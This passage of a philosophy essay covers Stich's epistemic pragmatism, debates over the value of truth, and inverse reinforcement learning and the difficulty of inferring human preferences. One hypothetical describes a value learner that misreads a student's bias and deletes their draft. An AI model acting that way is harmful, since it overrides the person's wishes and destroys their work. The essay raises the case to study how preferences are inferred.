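Counting studies can't settle the dispute, because the two sides count different things. Knobe looks for patterns that recur across groups, while Stich and Machery include any study that reports a difference, however small. Their list includes a study whose title begins "Intuitive Moral Judgments Are Robust". It also includes the 22-country study of Don and the impostor, which Knobe could cite too, because most people in most places gave the same answer.

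Kim and Yuan calculated that 85% of the studies in experimental philosophy that claimed a demographic effect failed to replicate, compared with 14% of the others. Stich and Machery reply that all the failures Knobe cites concern two papers, which were deliberately provocative and so attracted people who wanted to test them. Their reply is a fair reason not to dismiss every reported difference, but they admit that we know "next to nothing" about how stable these differences are.

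Some differences seem to be real. In a discussion at Daily Nous' *Which X-Phi Studies Replicate?*, Knobe pointed to two successful replications of Machery's finding that cultures differ in their judgements about reference, though he also recommended Machery's paper on how widely people share Gettier intuitions. When Krzysztof Sękowski and two colleagues tested the zebra story on 415 people, they replicated a 2001 finding that Indians were more willing than Americans to attribute knowledge, though the original evidence for this was weak.

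Philosophers may be the group that differs most clearly. Stich and Machery describe two surveys by the psychologists Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman, which included 75 and 129 philosophers along with hundreds of other academics. Philosophers' judgements about knowledge differed greatly from those of both the other academics and the general public.

Many philosophers have also held that we are less willing to say someone knows something when more depends on their being right. Researchers found virtually no sign of this among 3,530 people in 19 countries. Knobe counts that study as evidence of agreement across cultures, while Stich and Machery count it as evidence that philosophers are unusual. Both can be right. Philosophers may have learned to notice things that others miss, or to agree with their teachers, and we can't tell which from the surveys.

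### If people agree after all

Even if the Buick result had replicated, it would have been only indirect evidence about standards of reasoning. Bob reasons well, and Gettier's challenge depends on his belief being justified. People who disagree about whether Bob knows that Jill drives an American car can still agree that he ought to believe it. They can therefore agree on every rule for forming beliefs and disagree only about when to call the result "knowledge". Researchers could test Goodman's account more directly by asking people in several countries whether a gambler is justified in thinking that a number is due. The case of Charles is closer to such a test because it concerns whether a way of forming beliefs is good enough, but the cultural difference in that case disappeared on retesting.

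Agreement between groups wouldn't be enough to defend Goodman's account either, since people everywhere might share a fallacy. Stich's own argument didn't depend on finding real cultural differences. The philosopher Alvin Goldman had read him as relying on them, and Stich replied in 1991 that they only made the problem vivid. His "essential point" was that our concepts for evaluating beliefs are idiosyncratic, because there are many possible alternatives, whether or not anyone uses them.

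The failed replications don't affect this version of the argument. But without real examples, Stich can no longer answer critics by pointing to flourishing people who evaluate beliefs differently. He has to show that the mere possibility of other standards gives us a reason to doubt our own. A critic can say that our standards are better than the alternatives, perhaps because they lead us to the truth, and a survey of people's judgements about Bob couldn't refute that.

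## Whether good reasoning should be judged by truth

Someone who defends our standards of reasoning because they lead to the truth assumes that the truth is worth having. To test this assumption, Stich asks us to imagine a genie who offers to change the way we form beliefs. One change would give us more justified beliefs and fewer unjustified ones, and another would give us more true beliefs and fewer false ones. The genie handles the practical difficulties, so we only have to decide whether we want the result.

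Philosophers say that people value freedom from pain intrinsically, for its own sake, and a train ticket instrumentally, for where it takes them. Stich argues that for most of us neither justified beliefs nor true ones have intrinsic value, and that nobody has given a good reason to think they are the best means to anything else.

### Justification as one notion among many

Stich's example is Alvin Goldman's 1986 reliabilist analysis of justification. Goldman held that a belief is justified if the process that produced it would yield a high enough proportion of true beliefs. But a process can be reliable in some worlds and not others. Eyesight works well in our world but would be useless to the victim of Descartes's demon. Goldman thought that we ordinarily judge reliability by how a process performs in "normal worlds", where our most general beliefs about what exists are true. On this analysis,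 the demon's victim has justified beliefs, though they are nearly all false.

We could, for example, change Goldman's analysis of justification by measuring reliability in the actual world, or in whatever world the believer lives in, or by requiring a higher proportion of truths. Each change produces a slightly different notion, which Stich writes as JUSTIFIED*. Stich argues that if Goldman's analysis is even close to right, our notion is one of a huge family, and we have it only because of our history. If a genie offered him a choice between more justified beliefs and more JUSTIFIED* ones, he "would not know how to choose".

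Stich criticises Goldman's theory and any other project that decides between rules of reasoning by analysing our ordinary concepts. He calls such projects "analytic epistemology". If two cultures judge reasoning differently, like the two towns that disagreed about horoscopes, each may meet its own standards. Stich thinks knowing this would not help us at all in deciding how to reason.

He had one tentative example of a real culture with standards unlike ours. According to Barry Hallen and J. O. Sodipo, the Yoruba of West Africa distinguish what a person has witnessed from what they have inferred or heard from others. The Yoruba word *mo*, which dictionaries translate as "knowledge", covers only what the person has witnessed, so it leaves out most of science. An English speaker can find out that our beliefs about atoms count as knowledge but not as *mo*, and still not know which of the two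 to aim for.

Wesley Salmon had made a similar point about induction in 1957. P. F. Strawson had argued that relying on induction is reasonable because that is part of what "reasonable" means. Salmon replied that in that case it isn't clear why anyone should want to be reasonable.

Followers of Wittgenstein may answer that justification has to stop somewhere, and that nobody who understands the word "justified" can seriously ask whether we should have justified beliefs. Stich agrees that justification has to stop somewhere, but he doesn't think it stops here, because we can still ask whether the beliefs we call justified make us happy or help us predict and control nature.

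In *Epistemic Normativity*, Kornblith (1993) rejects most of Stich's conclusions but accepts this criticism. He points out that Goldman had more or less conceded it by saying that another notion of justification might be "preferable" to the ordinary one. An analysis of the ordinary notion can't explain what would make another one preferable.

Goldman, like Cohen, replied to Stich in the 1991 symposium on the book. He suggested that if other languages contain other ways of evaluating beliefs, "we might simply add the others to our repertoire". Stich answered that learning to apply a standard is different from caring about it. He could learn to grade beliefs by how well they agree with a sacred text, but he still wouldn't want the beliefs that scored highest.

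This is a good answer to Goldman, but the step from "one notion among many" to "not valuable in itself" is weak. A parent can recognize that she has these children rather than others by chance, and still care about them for their own sake. Stich himself uses the welfare of one's children as an example of something people value intrinsically. He also admits that he has no argument against a person who values justified belief for itself, though he calls such a person an "epistemic xenophobe". His conclusion is therefore partly a prediction about what most people would care about after hearing his argument.

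### True and TRUE*

The argument about truth has the same structure. Stich assumes that a belief is a state of the brain, and that it is true or false only because we pair it with some condition in the world. For example, we usually interpret the belief he would express by saying "Thales drank water" by following causal chains from its parts to things outside the head. One part leads back to an ancient Greek philosopher and another to H2O, so the belief is true if that man drank H2O.

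Another interpretation pairs the second part with H2O or XYZ. (XYZ is the philosopher Hilary Putnam's imaginary liquid, which seems just like water but has a different chemical composition.) The belief is then TRUE* if Thales drank either liquid. He presumably drank only H2O, so the belief is both true and TRUE*. But suppose an astronaut lands on a planet whose lakes are full of XYZ, takes a sip and thinks, "I am drinking water." Her belief is false but TRUE*.

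The number of such interpretations is unlimited. Stich holds that "a function is just a mapping" (quoted in Labinaz 2016, *Questioning Stephen Stich's Epistemic Pragmatism*), and that items mapped in one way can be mapped in many. The causal chains behind the usual interpretation are complicated and rather odd, and Stich thinks we inherited that interpretation largely by accident. He doubts that many people who understood this would still want true beliefs for their own sake more than TRUE* ones.

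Stich also argues that the usual interpretation applies only to minds built much like ours. A creature might store and use information extremely well in states that have no truth conditions. A person who insisted on having true beliefs would have to refuse an offer to become like that creature, however much better off the change would make them.

Gilbert Harman objected in the symposium that this concerns only what he calls transcendent truth, which applies to anyone's thoughts and depends on how we interpret them. Immanent truth applies only to one's own thoughts. For example, my belief that snow is white is immanently true if snow is white, and I don't have to interpret my brain to understand that.

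Stich replies with the example of a schoolboy who has never heard of valence, a measure of how atoms combine. A genie offers him new scientific concepts and many beliefs that leading scientists share. Stich argues that if the boy cares only about immanent truth, he should refuse, because his notion of truth doesn't yet apply to beliefs he can't form. But this doesn't seem to follow, because the boy can also want his future beliefs to be true, just as a man who wants to treat his friends well doesn't have to avoid making new ones.

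In *Relativism-pragmatism and the goals of cognition*, Miščević (1995) similarly defends truth as the standard for judging reasoning. Miščević argues that people don't choose how to interpret their own thoughts, so they can't be at fault for not considering alternative interpretations. An engineer who wonders whether a bridge will hold just wants to believe that it will hold only if that is true.

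The large number of alternatives also matters less than Stich suggests. In a 1994 review of the book, Miriam Solomon argues that if there are several acceptable notions of truth, we should stop thinking that only one set of beliefs can be true, but we needn't stop caring about truth. Stich does not show that the alternatives differ by more than an occasional belief. Loewer (1993), in *The Value of Truth*, adds that what counts as money also depends on people's attitudes, and nobody concludes that money is worthless.

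William Lycan, the remaining defender of truth in the symposium, agreed with Stich that truth looks unimpressive beside its "close cousins". But he argued that we should keep it because we rely on it to communicate. He compared it to driving on the right, where the choice of side doesn't matter as long as everyone uses the same one, but switching is disruptive.

Stich doubts that we rely on truth very much. He adds that a country has to change the side of the road it drives on all at once, as Sweden did, because there are only two sides. But there are many notions close to truth, so we might reach a better one by small changes. Lycan thinks that natural selection could hardly do better than give us methods that tend to produce true beliefs. Stich thinks truth is too odd a relation for natural selection to have been good at producing it, but he admits that neither of them has much evidence.

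### Harry's flight

Even if truth has no intrinsic value, it could still be the most useful thing to aim for. Stich's counterexample is Harry, who believes that his 8 a.m. flight leaves at nine. This false belief saves his life, because he misses the flight and it crashes.

Loewer replies that this doesn't show that false beliefs are useful, just as a lottery win doesn't show that lottery tickets are a good investment. He supposes that Harry thinks eight and nine are equally likely and must decide when to leave home. The figures below show how good each outcome would be for Harry.

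| | Flight at eight, which crashes | Flight at eight, which lands safely | Flight at nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1% | 49% | 50% |
| Leave home at seven | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Leave home at eight | 8 | 8 | 11 |

If Harry finds out nothing more, he should leave at seven, which has an expected value of 9.9. If he first learns the true departure time, he will leave at seven for the earlier flight and at eight for the later one, and the expected value rises to 10.4. If he instead believes the flight is at nine whenever it is at eight, and at eight whenever it is at nine, the expected value falls to 9.0. (Loewer gives 8.9, apparently an arithmetic error.) On these figures, Harry does better with true beliefs than with reversed ones unless the early plane's chance of crashing is above 30%.

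Loewer proves more generally that a person who updates probabilities correctly and chooses the option with the best expected outcome never expects to lose by learning a truth that bears on the decision, as long as learning it is free.

Harry would do even better with beliefs that were true except when a false one would save him. Loewer grants this, but points out that Harry has no way to aim for such beliefs. If he knew he would be better off believing "nine", he would in effect know that the early plane would crash, and he could stay at home.

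The genie doesn't have this problem, because he can foresee the crash and give Harry the useful false belief without telling him why. So Stich and Loewer are partly answering different questions. Loewer shows that people usually do best to seek truth, given what they can know. Stich asks what we would accept from someone who knew everything, and he is right that a few well-chosen false beliefs would leave us better off.

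Loewer's proof also counts only what happens when people act on their beliefs. But a belief can affect someone's life in other ways, for instance by keeping them cheerful.

### Epistemic pragmatism

Stich proposes that we stop looking for a special standard for beliefs. On his epistemic pragmatism, one way of reasoning is better than another if it is more likely to bring about what the person using it intrinsically values, such as health or happiness. To compare two ways of reasoning, we list the possible results of adopting each, multiply the value of each result by its probability, and add up the products.

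Stich's favourite evidence comes from the psychologist Shelley Taylor and her colleagues. *Strategic Reliabilism* (Bishop and Trout 2008) quotes his summary that unrealistically optimistic patients with HIV coped better and their infection progressed more slowly. Healthier patients might also find it easier to be optimistic, but suppose that optimism does help. Ruth and Sam have the same illness, and each could think about it hopefully or accurately. Both value living another five years at 100. Ruth values putting her affairs in order at 10, and Sam, who has young children, values it at 50. The numbers here are invented.

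| Way of thinking | Chance of living five more years | Chance of putting affairs in order | Expected value for Ruth | Expected value for Sam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 70% | 40% | 74 | 90 |
| Accurate | 60% | 90% | 69 | 105 |

Hopeful thinking is better for Ruth, and accurate thinking is better for Sam. On Stich's view, there is no further question about which way of reasoning is better overall. Which one is better for a person also depends on circumstances. If Ruth had a different illness, one whose early symptoms patients must notice to get treatment in time, hopeful thinking might cut her chance of living five years to 50%. Its expected value would then be only 54, and she should think accurately too.

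This is relativism, but it doesn't imply that every way of reasoning is as good as any other. A gambler who wants to keep his money reasons badly by his own standard if he bets on numbers because they are "due". Someone who values truth for its own sake can judge reasoning partly by whether it leads to truth. Stich allows that scientists may have the goal of discovering important truths. Solomon thinks this is inconsistent with the rest of the book, but it seems consistent if Stich claims only that *most* people wouldn't value truth for itself.

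Epistemic pragmatism makes it harder to show that the subjects in the experiments Stich relies on reasoned badly, because a wrong answer alone isn't enough. Most people who read about Linda got the answer wrong, but nobody measured whether their way of judging probability served them worse over a lifetime than another method they could have learned. As Cherniak's point about quick methods suggests, judging by resemblance might serve people well despite occasional mistakes. Psychologists could still investigate this by studying how people's reasoning affects their lives, so unlike strict charity, pragmatism doesn't settle by definition how well people reason.

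Solomon adds that the experiments give no reason to think people are better at pursuing happiness than truth. Some evidence suggests that people also misjudge what will make them happy.

Harman also objected that one could easily turn Stich's argument against caring about true beliefs into an argument against caring whether our desires come true, and left this as "an exercise for the reader". Stich says he has tried the exercise repeatedly and failed. The genie in Stich's argument offers to change our minds and leave the world as it is. The matching offer for desires would be to make us want whatever the world already contains, as the Stoics recommended, and hardly anyone is tempted by that.

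But this reply doesn't cover every way to do the exercise. If beliefs need an interpretation, so do desires. On the usual interpretation, Ruth's desire for health is satisfied if she is healthy, but on another it is SATISFIED* if she is healthy or rich. If we have no reason to prefer true beliefs to TRUE* ones, it is hard to see why we should prefer satisfied desires to SATISFIED* ones. Yet a pragmatist has to prefer satisfied desires, because otherwise a way of thinking that made Ruth rich and ill would count as a success.

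Stich could reply that Ruth simply wants to be healthy and needn't care how anyone interprets her brain. That seems right, but the engineer can then say that she simply wants to avoid believing the bridge will hold when it won't.

### Strategic reliabilism

The philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout share Stich's wish for a theory that helps people reason better, but they keep truth at its centre. Their strategic reliabilism evaluates a way of reasoning by three things:

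- **Reliability.** They measure the proportion of its judgements that are true, over the range of problems the person can expect to meet. It should also be consistent across different kinds of problem. Our judgements of colour, for example, are less reliable in artificial light.
- **Cost.** They use time as a rough measure of the effort a method takes to learn and use.
- **Significance.** A person who reasons perfectly about the distance between her shoelaces and keeps walking into traffic isn't an excellent reasoner.

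One piece of their advice concerns the planning fallacy, the common tendency to underestimate how long a project will take. People usually estimate by imagining the steps and adding up the time for each. They would do better to start from how long similar projects took them, and then adjust for anything unusual about this one.

Bishop and Trout accept that false beliefs sometimes make people's lives better. In such cases, they say, the best reasoning conflicts with the person's interests, which may matter more. Kornblith also distinguishes whether a belief is well supported from whether it is worth holding. If he could bring about world peace by holding a badly supported belief, he would think it well worth holding, but still badly supported. On Stich's view this is a contradiction, because a way of forming beliefs that brings about what we value most is good reasoning.

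Stich could reply that he is replacing the ordinary notion of good reasoning, not describing it. He would then have to show that his replacement is more useful. Bishop and Trout think it is less useful, because people value such different things that a pragmatist can give hardly any general advice. A reliabilist can tell everyone how to work out what a positive medical test means, and this advice will usually help them, whatever they want. Bishop and Trout add that truth explains why many beliefs are useful. For example, buildings tend to stay up when engineers are right about the strength of their materials.

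In a separate paper, Bishop conceded more to Stich, accepting his arguments that we have no good reason to value true beliefs. But he thought we can't help valuing them, just as a father can't help loving a prodigal son who doesn't deserve it. He argued that a theory of reasoning should allow for this weakness, as it allows for our poor memories, so even pragmatists have a practical reason to prefer a theory based on truth.

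Stich doesn't object in principle to this kind of argument, but he isn't convinced. Bishop cites no studies showing that people are drawn to true beliefs even when those beliefs harm them. Even with such studies, the argument would depend on whether people would still be drawn to true beliefs after accepting Stich's account of what truth is, and Bishop can only speculate about that.

This is a fair criticism, but it applies equally to Stich. He predicted in 1991 that most people would lose interest in true beliefs once they saw how accidental our notion of truth is, and he had no studies to support this either. His answer also doesn't affect the argument that reliabilists can give more useful advice, because that argument doesn't depend on how people would feel about truth after reading philosophy.

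### Whether pragmatists need true beliefs about consequences

Kornblith argues that anyone who wants anything at all has a reason to want true beliefs. People who care only about happiness might adopt a way of thinking because it produces beliefs that make them happy. But to choose well between two toasters, they must work out what each toaster will do and how much they will like the result. Their new way of thinking would give them only the beliefs about the toasters that make them happiest, so they may buy one that starts a fire.

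People who switch to believing whatever makes them happiest will be unable to tell that the switch was a mistake, because if they later compare their way of thinking with another, they will believe whatever makes them happiest about that too. Kornblith concludes that we should judge ways of reasoning mainly by whether they lead to the truth, though speed and other things also count. McGrath summarises the argument in *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity* as applying to any creature that uses beliefs to weigh costs and benefits, "no matter what desires" it has.

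Kornblith has shown that pragmatists need to care a good deal about truth, but not that truth must be their standard. He assumes that a way of thinking that passes Stich's test would produce mostly false beliefs. But the test covers all the consequences of how people think, so a way of thinking that led to kitchen fires would score low. In his reply to Bishop, Stich has in mind beliefs that are mostly true, with false ones only where they do more good. Ruth, for example, could be quite accurate about toasters and too hopeful about her illness.

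The harder question is how anyone could identify the useful exceptions. Without a genie, someone has to find out accurately what different beliefs lead to. Researchers, rather than Ruth herself, could discover that optimism helps patients like her, but they would have to be right about how long the patients lived. Any other test of reasoning has a similar difficulty, because a reliabilist also has to reason somehow about which methods are reliable. But a reliabilist can do this with the methods the theory recommends, whereas a pragmatist who recommends a comforting false belief can't rely on that belief to check whether it still helps.

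Kornblith acknowledges in a note that he hasn't answered Stich's argument about TRUE* beliefs. Perhaps people who weigh costs and benefits need only TRUE* beliefs about consequences. The astronaut by the lake of XYZ has a TRUE* belief that the lake contains water. This belief will serve her perfectly well if XYZ quenches thirst and does no harm, but it may kill her if XYZ is poisonous. To know whether TRUE* beliefs about water are good enough, she has to know whether XYZ is poisonous. It wouldn't help her to learn that "XYZ is safe" is TRUE* on some interpretation that pairs "safe" with "safe or deadly".

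## What a value learner loses by dropping charity

Anyone who wants to judge reasoning by what people intrinsically value must first find out what those values are. A value learner is a machine system that infers what a person wants from their actions or words. Its designers face the same problem as an interpreter, because different combinations of belief and desire can explain the same act. But the designers have to write their solution as an equation, which makes it easier to see what charity contributes.

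### From choices to rewards

In reinforcement learning, programmers give a machine a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing it could do in each situation, and the machine works out how to earn as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning runs the other way: the machine observes someone's behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. This requires an assumption about how people with given wants behave. The usual one is that a person chooses an option *a* with probability

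P(a) ∝ exp(βR(a))

Here R(a) is the option's value to the person, and β measures how reliably the person chooses valuable options. If β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, they come closer to always choosing the best option. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) calls this the most common model of human feedback. Chatbot developers use a version of it when they ask people which of two answers is better and train a model to predict their choices.

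If Maya chooses A over B 80% of the time, the odds are four to one, so exp(β(R(A) − R(B))) = 4 and β(R(A) − R(B)) = ln 4, or about 1.39. Many values of β fit her choices equally well.

| β | R(A) − R(B) | What this implies about Maya |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | She prefers A |
| 1 | 1.39 | She prefers A |
| −1 | −1.39 | She prefers B, but tends to choose what she likes less |

The difference between β = 2 and β = 1 is usually harmless, because it only rescales the rewards. But a machine that accepted β = −1 would try to give Maya option B. Watching her choose among more options wouldn't help, because the predictions depend only on the product of β and R, which stays the same when both change sign.

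Researchers exclude the last row by stipulating that β can't be negative, as *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) does. This stipulation serves as a principle of charity because it assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones. It is much weaker than Dennett's assumption of perfect rationality, since with a β close to 0, Maya could choose the worse option nearly half the time.

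When an action has uncertain results, the learner must also know what Maya expects to happen. Economists often assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs about the chances match the real chances. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that researchers can sometimes do without this assumption if they already know the reward. For example, if a player who is serving just wants to win the game, researchers can infer the player's beliefs from their choices. Davidson's two demands on an interpreter have counterparts here, because assuming rational expectations makes people's beliefs true and assuming a positive β makes their choices fit their beliefs and desires.

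The two assumptions together still don't fully determine the reward function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a family of changes to the rewards that leave behaviour the same. They work like a deposit that someone pays on entering a room and gets back with interest on leaving. The deposit changes the reward at each step but gives nobody a reason to change their plans.

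### Why simplicity doesn't settle the matter

Maya's case is an example of a general result. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) supposed that a learner knows exactly how the world works and what a person would do in every situation, so observing more of the person's behaviour would teach it nothing. They divided the person into a reward function, R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. The learner knows what behaviour p produces from R, but has to infer p and R separately.

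Armstrong and Mindermann prove in one line that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. They pair the reward function with a planner that would produce that behaviour whatever the reward was. They add a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about a learner that knows nothing about the reward. Whatever the learner does, there is some reward function on which its regret (the gap between the best achievable result and what it achieves) is at least half the largest regret possible.

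This isn't surprising, since the learner has assumed nothing about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's more striking claim is that it doesn't help to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when many theories fit their data. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and consider the following rivals to the intended explanation.

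| Explanation | Planner | Reward function | What would help this person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | chooses the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | letting them do exactly what they do now |
| Fully anti-rational | chooses the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | making them do anything else |
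| Indifferent | produces the same behaviour whatever the reward | 0 for everything | nothing |
| Reversed | the intended planner, turned upside down | the intended rewards with their signs changed | whatever is worst for them on the intended explanation |

The argument that the first three are simple has four steps:

1. Take the simplest combination of planner and reward that fits the behaviour.
2. A program that produces this combination needs only a little more code to produce the behaviour, by applying the planner to the reward.
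3. Given the behaviour, a little more code produces the fully rational, anti-rational or indifferent explanation. For instance, the program can give a reward of 1 to any action that matches the behaviour.
4. So none of these three explanations is much more complex than the simplest one.

The reversed explanation has only two more minus signs than the intended one, so a value learner can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite by preferring simpler explanations.

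The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which the extra code is short. The argument would fail in a language invented so that a single character stood for the intended explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that similar results hold if complexity includes the time a program takes to run.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the intended explanation is *more* complex than the degenerate ones. A full account of someone's biases would have to include many details, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to specify what counts as a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence from Nisbett's group that cultures differ about this, though that evidence looks weaker now than it did when they wrote. But their other example, the lasting disagreement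 over Allais's choices, is enough to show that people who agree about the behaviour can disagree about whether it is a mistake. Even if the conjecture is false, the learner is no better off than if the explanations were equally simple.

In physics, two theories that always make the same predictions are equally useful, so nobody needs to choose between them. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post that draws on the paper, contrasts this with preferences. A machine that only predicted Maya's choices wouldn't need to decide whether she wants A or B, but one that acts for her would.

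Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a value learner needs "normative assumptions" that it can't get from observation alone. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Their conclusion partly supports Davidson's view that charity is not optional. It shows that an interpreter who has only behaviour to go on must assume something, though not that the assumption has to be charity.

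The result also applies only to behaviour. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker with Bob and has three kings and two tens. Bob is betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet, either because she wants his money and thinks she will win, or because she wants to flatter him and thinks she will lose. Someone who could see how her brain estimates her chances might find that it uses the cards, which would suggest that she wants the money. If it uses Bob's confidence instead, she probably wants to flatter him.

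David Lewis's interpreter, who knows every physical fact about Karl, could use this kind of evidence. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts this interpreter with Davidson's, who can observe only behaviour. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the reader of Alice's program must know what its parts stand for. A brain doesn't come with labels such as "chance of winning", so some of the problem of interpretation remains.

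### Mistakes read as wishes

A designer might respond by keeping full charity, so that the learner assumes people have true beliefs and choose well. The learner would then have no way to recognise people's mistakes.

Suppose a roulette player bets €10 on red and raises her bet to €40 after three losses. The wheel has 37 pockets, of which 18 are red, so her chance of winning is 48.6% each time. On average, she loses about €0.27 on the small bet and €1.08 on the large one. A learner that assumes she knows the odds can't explain the larger bet by a desire for money. It has to infer that she likes betting more after losing.

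| Explanation | Her chance of winning after three losses, as she sees it | What she wants | How a machine might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full charity | 48.6% | to bet more after losing | find her a table with a higher limit |
| Gambler's fallacy | 60%, say | to win back her money | explain that the wheel has no memory |

If she thinks red is due and puts her chance at 60%, she expects to gain €8 from the larger bet, so a desire for money is enough to explain her choice.

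Allowing for random slips doesn't solve the problem if she does this every night. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the similar example of someone who smokes every day but wants to quit. A model could predict their smoking very accurately and still be wrong about what they value.

Some gamblers do enjoy the thrill of a large bet. The machine could explain the odds to the player and see whether she stops. But this test also relies on some charity, because it assumes she will respond sensibly to the explanation.

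A learner that corrects for the wrong human bias can do as badly as one that corrects for none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who allows two weeks for writing a paper, starts a month early and still misses the deadline, having underestimated how long the work would take. A learner that attributes this behaviour to impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

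### What the weaker rules could supply

The suggestion that a learner could start from the rules philosophers have proposed in place of charity is an inference from Armstrong and Mindermann's result, as is the comparison below. They don't discuss those rules themselves.

Cherniak's condition of minimal rationality requires a believer to make some but not all of the appropriate inferences and choices. This excludes the fully anti-rational explanation, because someone who always does the worst thing by their own standards never does anything appropriate. The reversed explanation, on which Maya really prefers B, is harder to exclude because she chooses B 20% of the time, which counts as "some". Cherniak also requires an agent to avoid *enough* inappropriate actions, which would exclude the reversed explanation if "enough" meant more than half. But he left that threshold vague, and a learner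 needs it to determine the sign of β.

Minimal rationality also doesn't rule out the fully rational explanation, so a learner could still treat the roulette player's mistake as a wish. It would be more useful if combined with an account of which inferences people find hard. *More Than Irrational* (2025) takes roughly this approach. It models irrational behaviour as the result of rational methods under limited memory, and infers those limits as well.

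Under Grandy's principle of humanity, the learner would look for wants and errors that a human could intelligibly have in the circumstances. This seems to exclude all four rivals. Wanting to win money and thinking that red is due is a familiar human state of mind, but wanting exactly whatever one happens to do is not. But someone must tell the learner what people typically want and how they typically go wrong. If designers rely on their imagination, they will miss the errors that surprised psychologists.

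Stich's similarity account suggests comparing Maya with someone the learner already understands, such as Ruth. If the two are alike in most other ways, the learner could suppose that Maya's planner works like Ruth's. But Ruth's behaviour has the same rival explanations as Maya's, so the learner must have found out about Ruth in some other way. Stich's interpreters start from their own beliefs and desires. A machine may have none, or ones very unlike ours, so it would have to start from a human's instead. And because similarity provides no standard of good reasoning, the learner couldn't tell which of the women's shared habits to help Maya overcome.

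### Experiments with simulated biases

Evans and colleagues built something like the principle of humanity into a learner, though they didn't describe it that way. Their model allowed for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a human kind of impatience. In a simple version, a reward *d* days away is worth only 1/(1 + *d*) of its full value. Someone who discounts this way prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to them today. But if both rewards are 30 days further away, the same person prefers to wait for the larger one, because the $110 is worth $3.44 and the $100 only $3.23.

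In their test, a simulated person walked through a small town and ate at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model that didn't account for this kind of impatience inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. But on the way to the café, the person had taken a longer route that avoided a doughnut shop, as someone who expected to give in to temptation might. The full model, which accounted for impatience, gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café.

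Evans and colleagues also showed the three trips to 50 people, and 54% thought the person preferred the café. With a margin of error of seven points, that is not a clear majority. This comparison also tests only whether the model agrees with human observers, who might share a mistake. Evans and colleagues called for other ways to judge such models.

Shah and colleagues tried to make the learner infer people's biases. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator, most of them biased in some way, moving around small mazes with rewards in seven squares. A neural network had to infer where the rewards were. The researchers measured what share of the maximum possible reward someone would earn by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards. They also tested how well the network predicted the demonstrator's moves when the walls changed but the rewards didn't.

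| What the learner started with | Reward earned, average over all demonstrators | Moves predicted correctly, unbiased demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption of perfect choices | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assumption of good choices with random slips | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| True rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 mazes | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Near-perfect choices, then adjusted to fit the behaviour | 86.4% | 63.6% |
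| No assumption about rationality | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The learner that assumed nothing about rationality made the best predictions but earned almost no reward. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would lead one to expect this, since a learner can predict behaviour well without correctly separating wants from mistakes. The learner that began by assuming near-perfect rationality, and could revise that assumption, earned much more reward.

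The learner that was given many of the true rewards did slightly better still, without any assumption that anyone was rational. Psychologists use a similar method when they pay people for correct answers, as Tversky and Kahneman did with the die. But the method requires someone to know what people want, and Shah and colleagues knew because they had programmed the demonstrators.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) explains why such studies rely on simulation. To check a learner's answers about real people, researchers would need to know what those people wanted, and their own way of finding out might rest on the same wrong assumptions as the learner's. The paper simulates several biases and finds that treating a biased person as someone who makes random slips could be worse than learning nothing from the behaviour.

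They also found that biased people can reveal more about their preferences than rational ones. In one simulation, a driver had one of four sets of preferences, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned well ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever their preferences, so watching them left all four possibilities open. Short-sighted drivers who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake. A learner that knew a driver was short-sighted could remove about half of its uncertainty about the driver's preferences, as much as narrowing four equally likely possibilities to two.

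This benefit depends on a good model of the bias, though knowing the type of bias was often enough, without knowing its exact strength. Similarly, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that estimating β instead of setting it to 1 improved inference from some simulated biased choices.

No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters how much harm a small error does. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that, in the worst case, an arbitrarily small error in a model of human behaviour can lead to a very large error about what people want. But the proof relies on a person who behaves oddly in exactly the situations that the learner happened to see. Under a smoothness condition, which roughly means that making chocolate more rewarding never makes someone less likely to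 choose it over vanilla, the expected error about what people want is at most proportional to the average error in the model.

This is encouraging for anyone gradually improving a model of human error. It doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because Hong and colleagues assume that the correct model and enough data would identify the true reward. Behaviour alone can't show which model is correct, or even how close a given model is.

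### Results from 2025 and 2026

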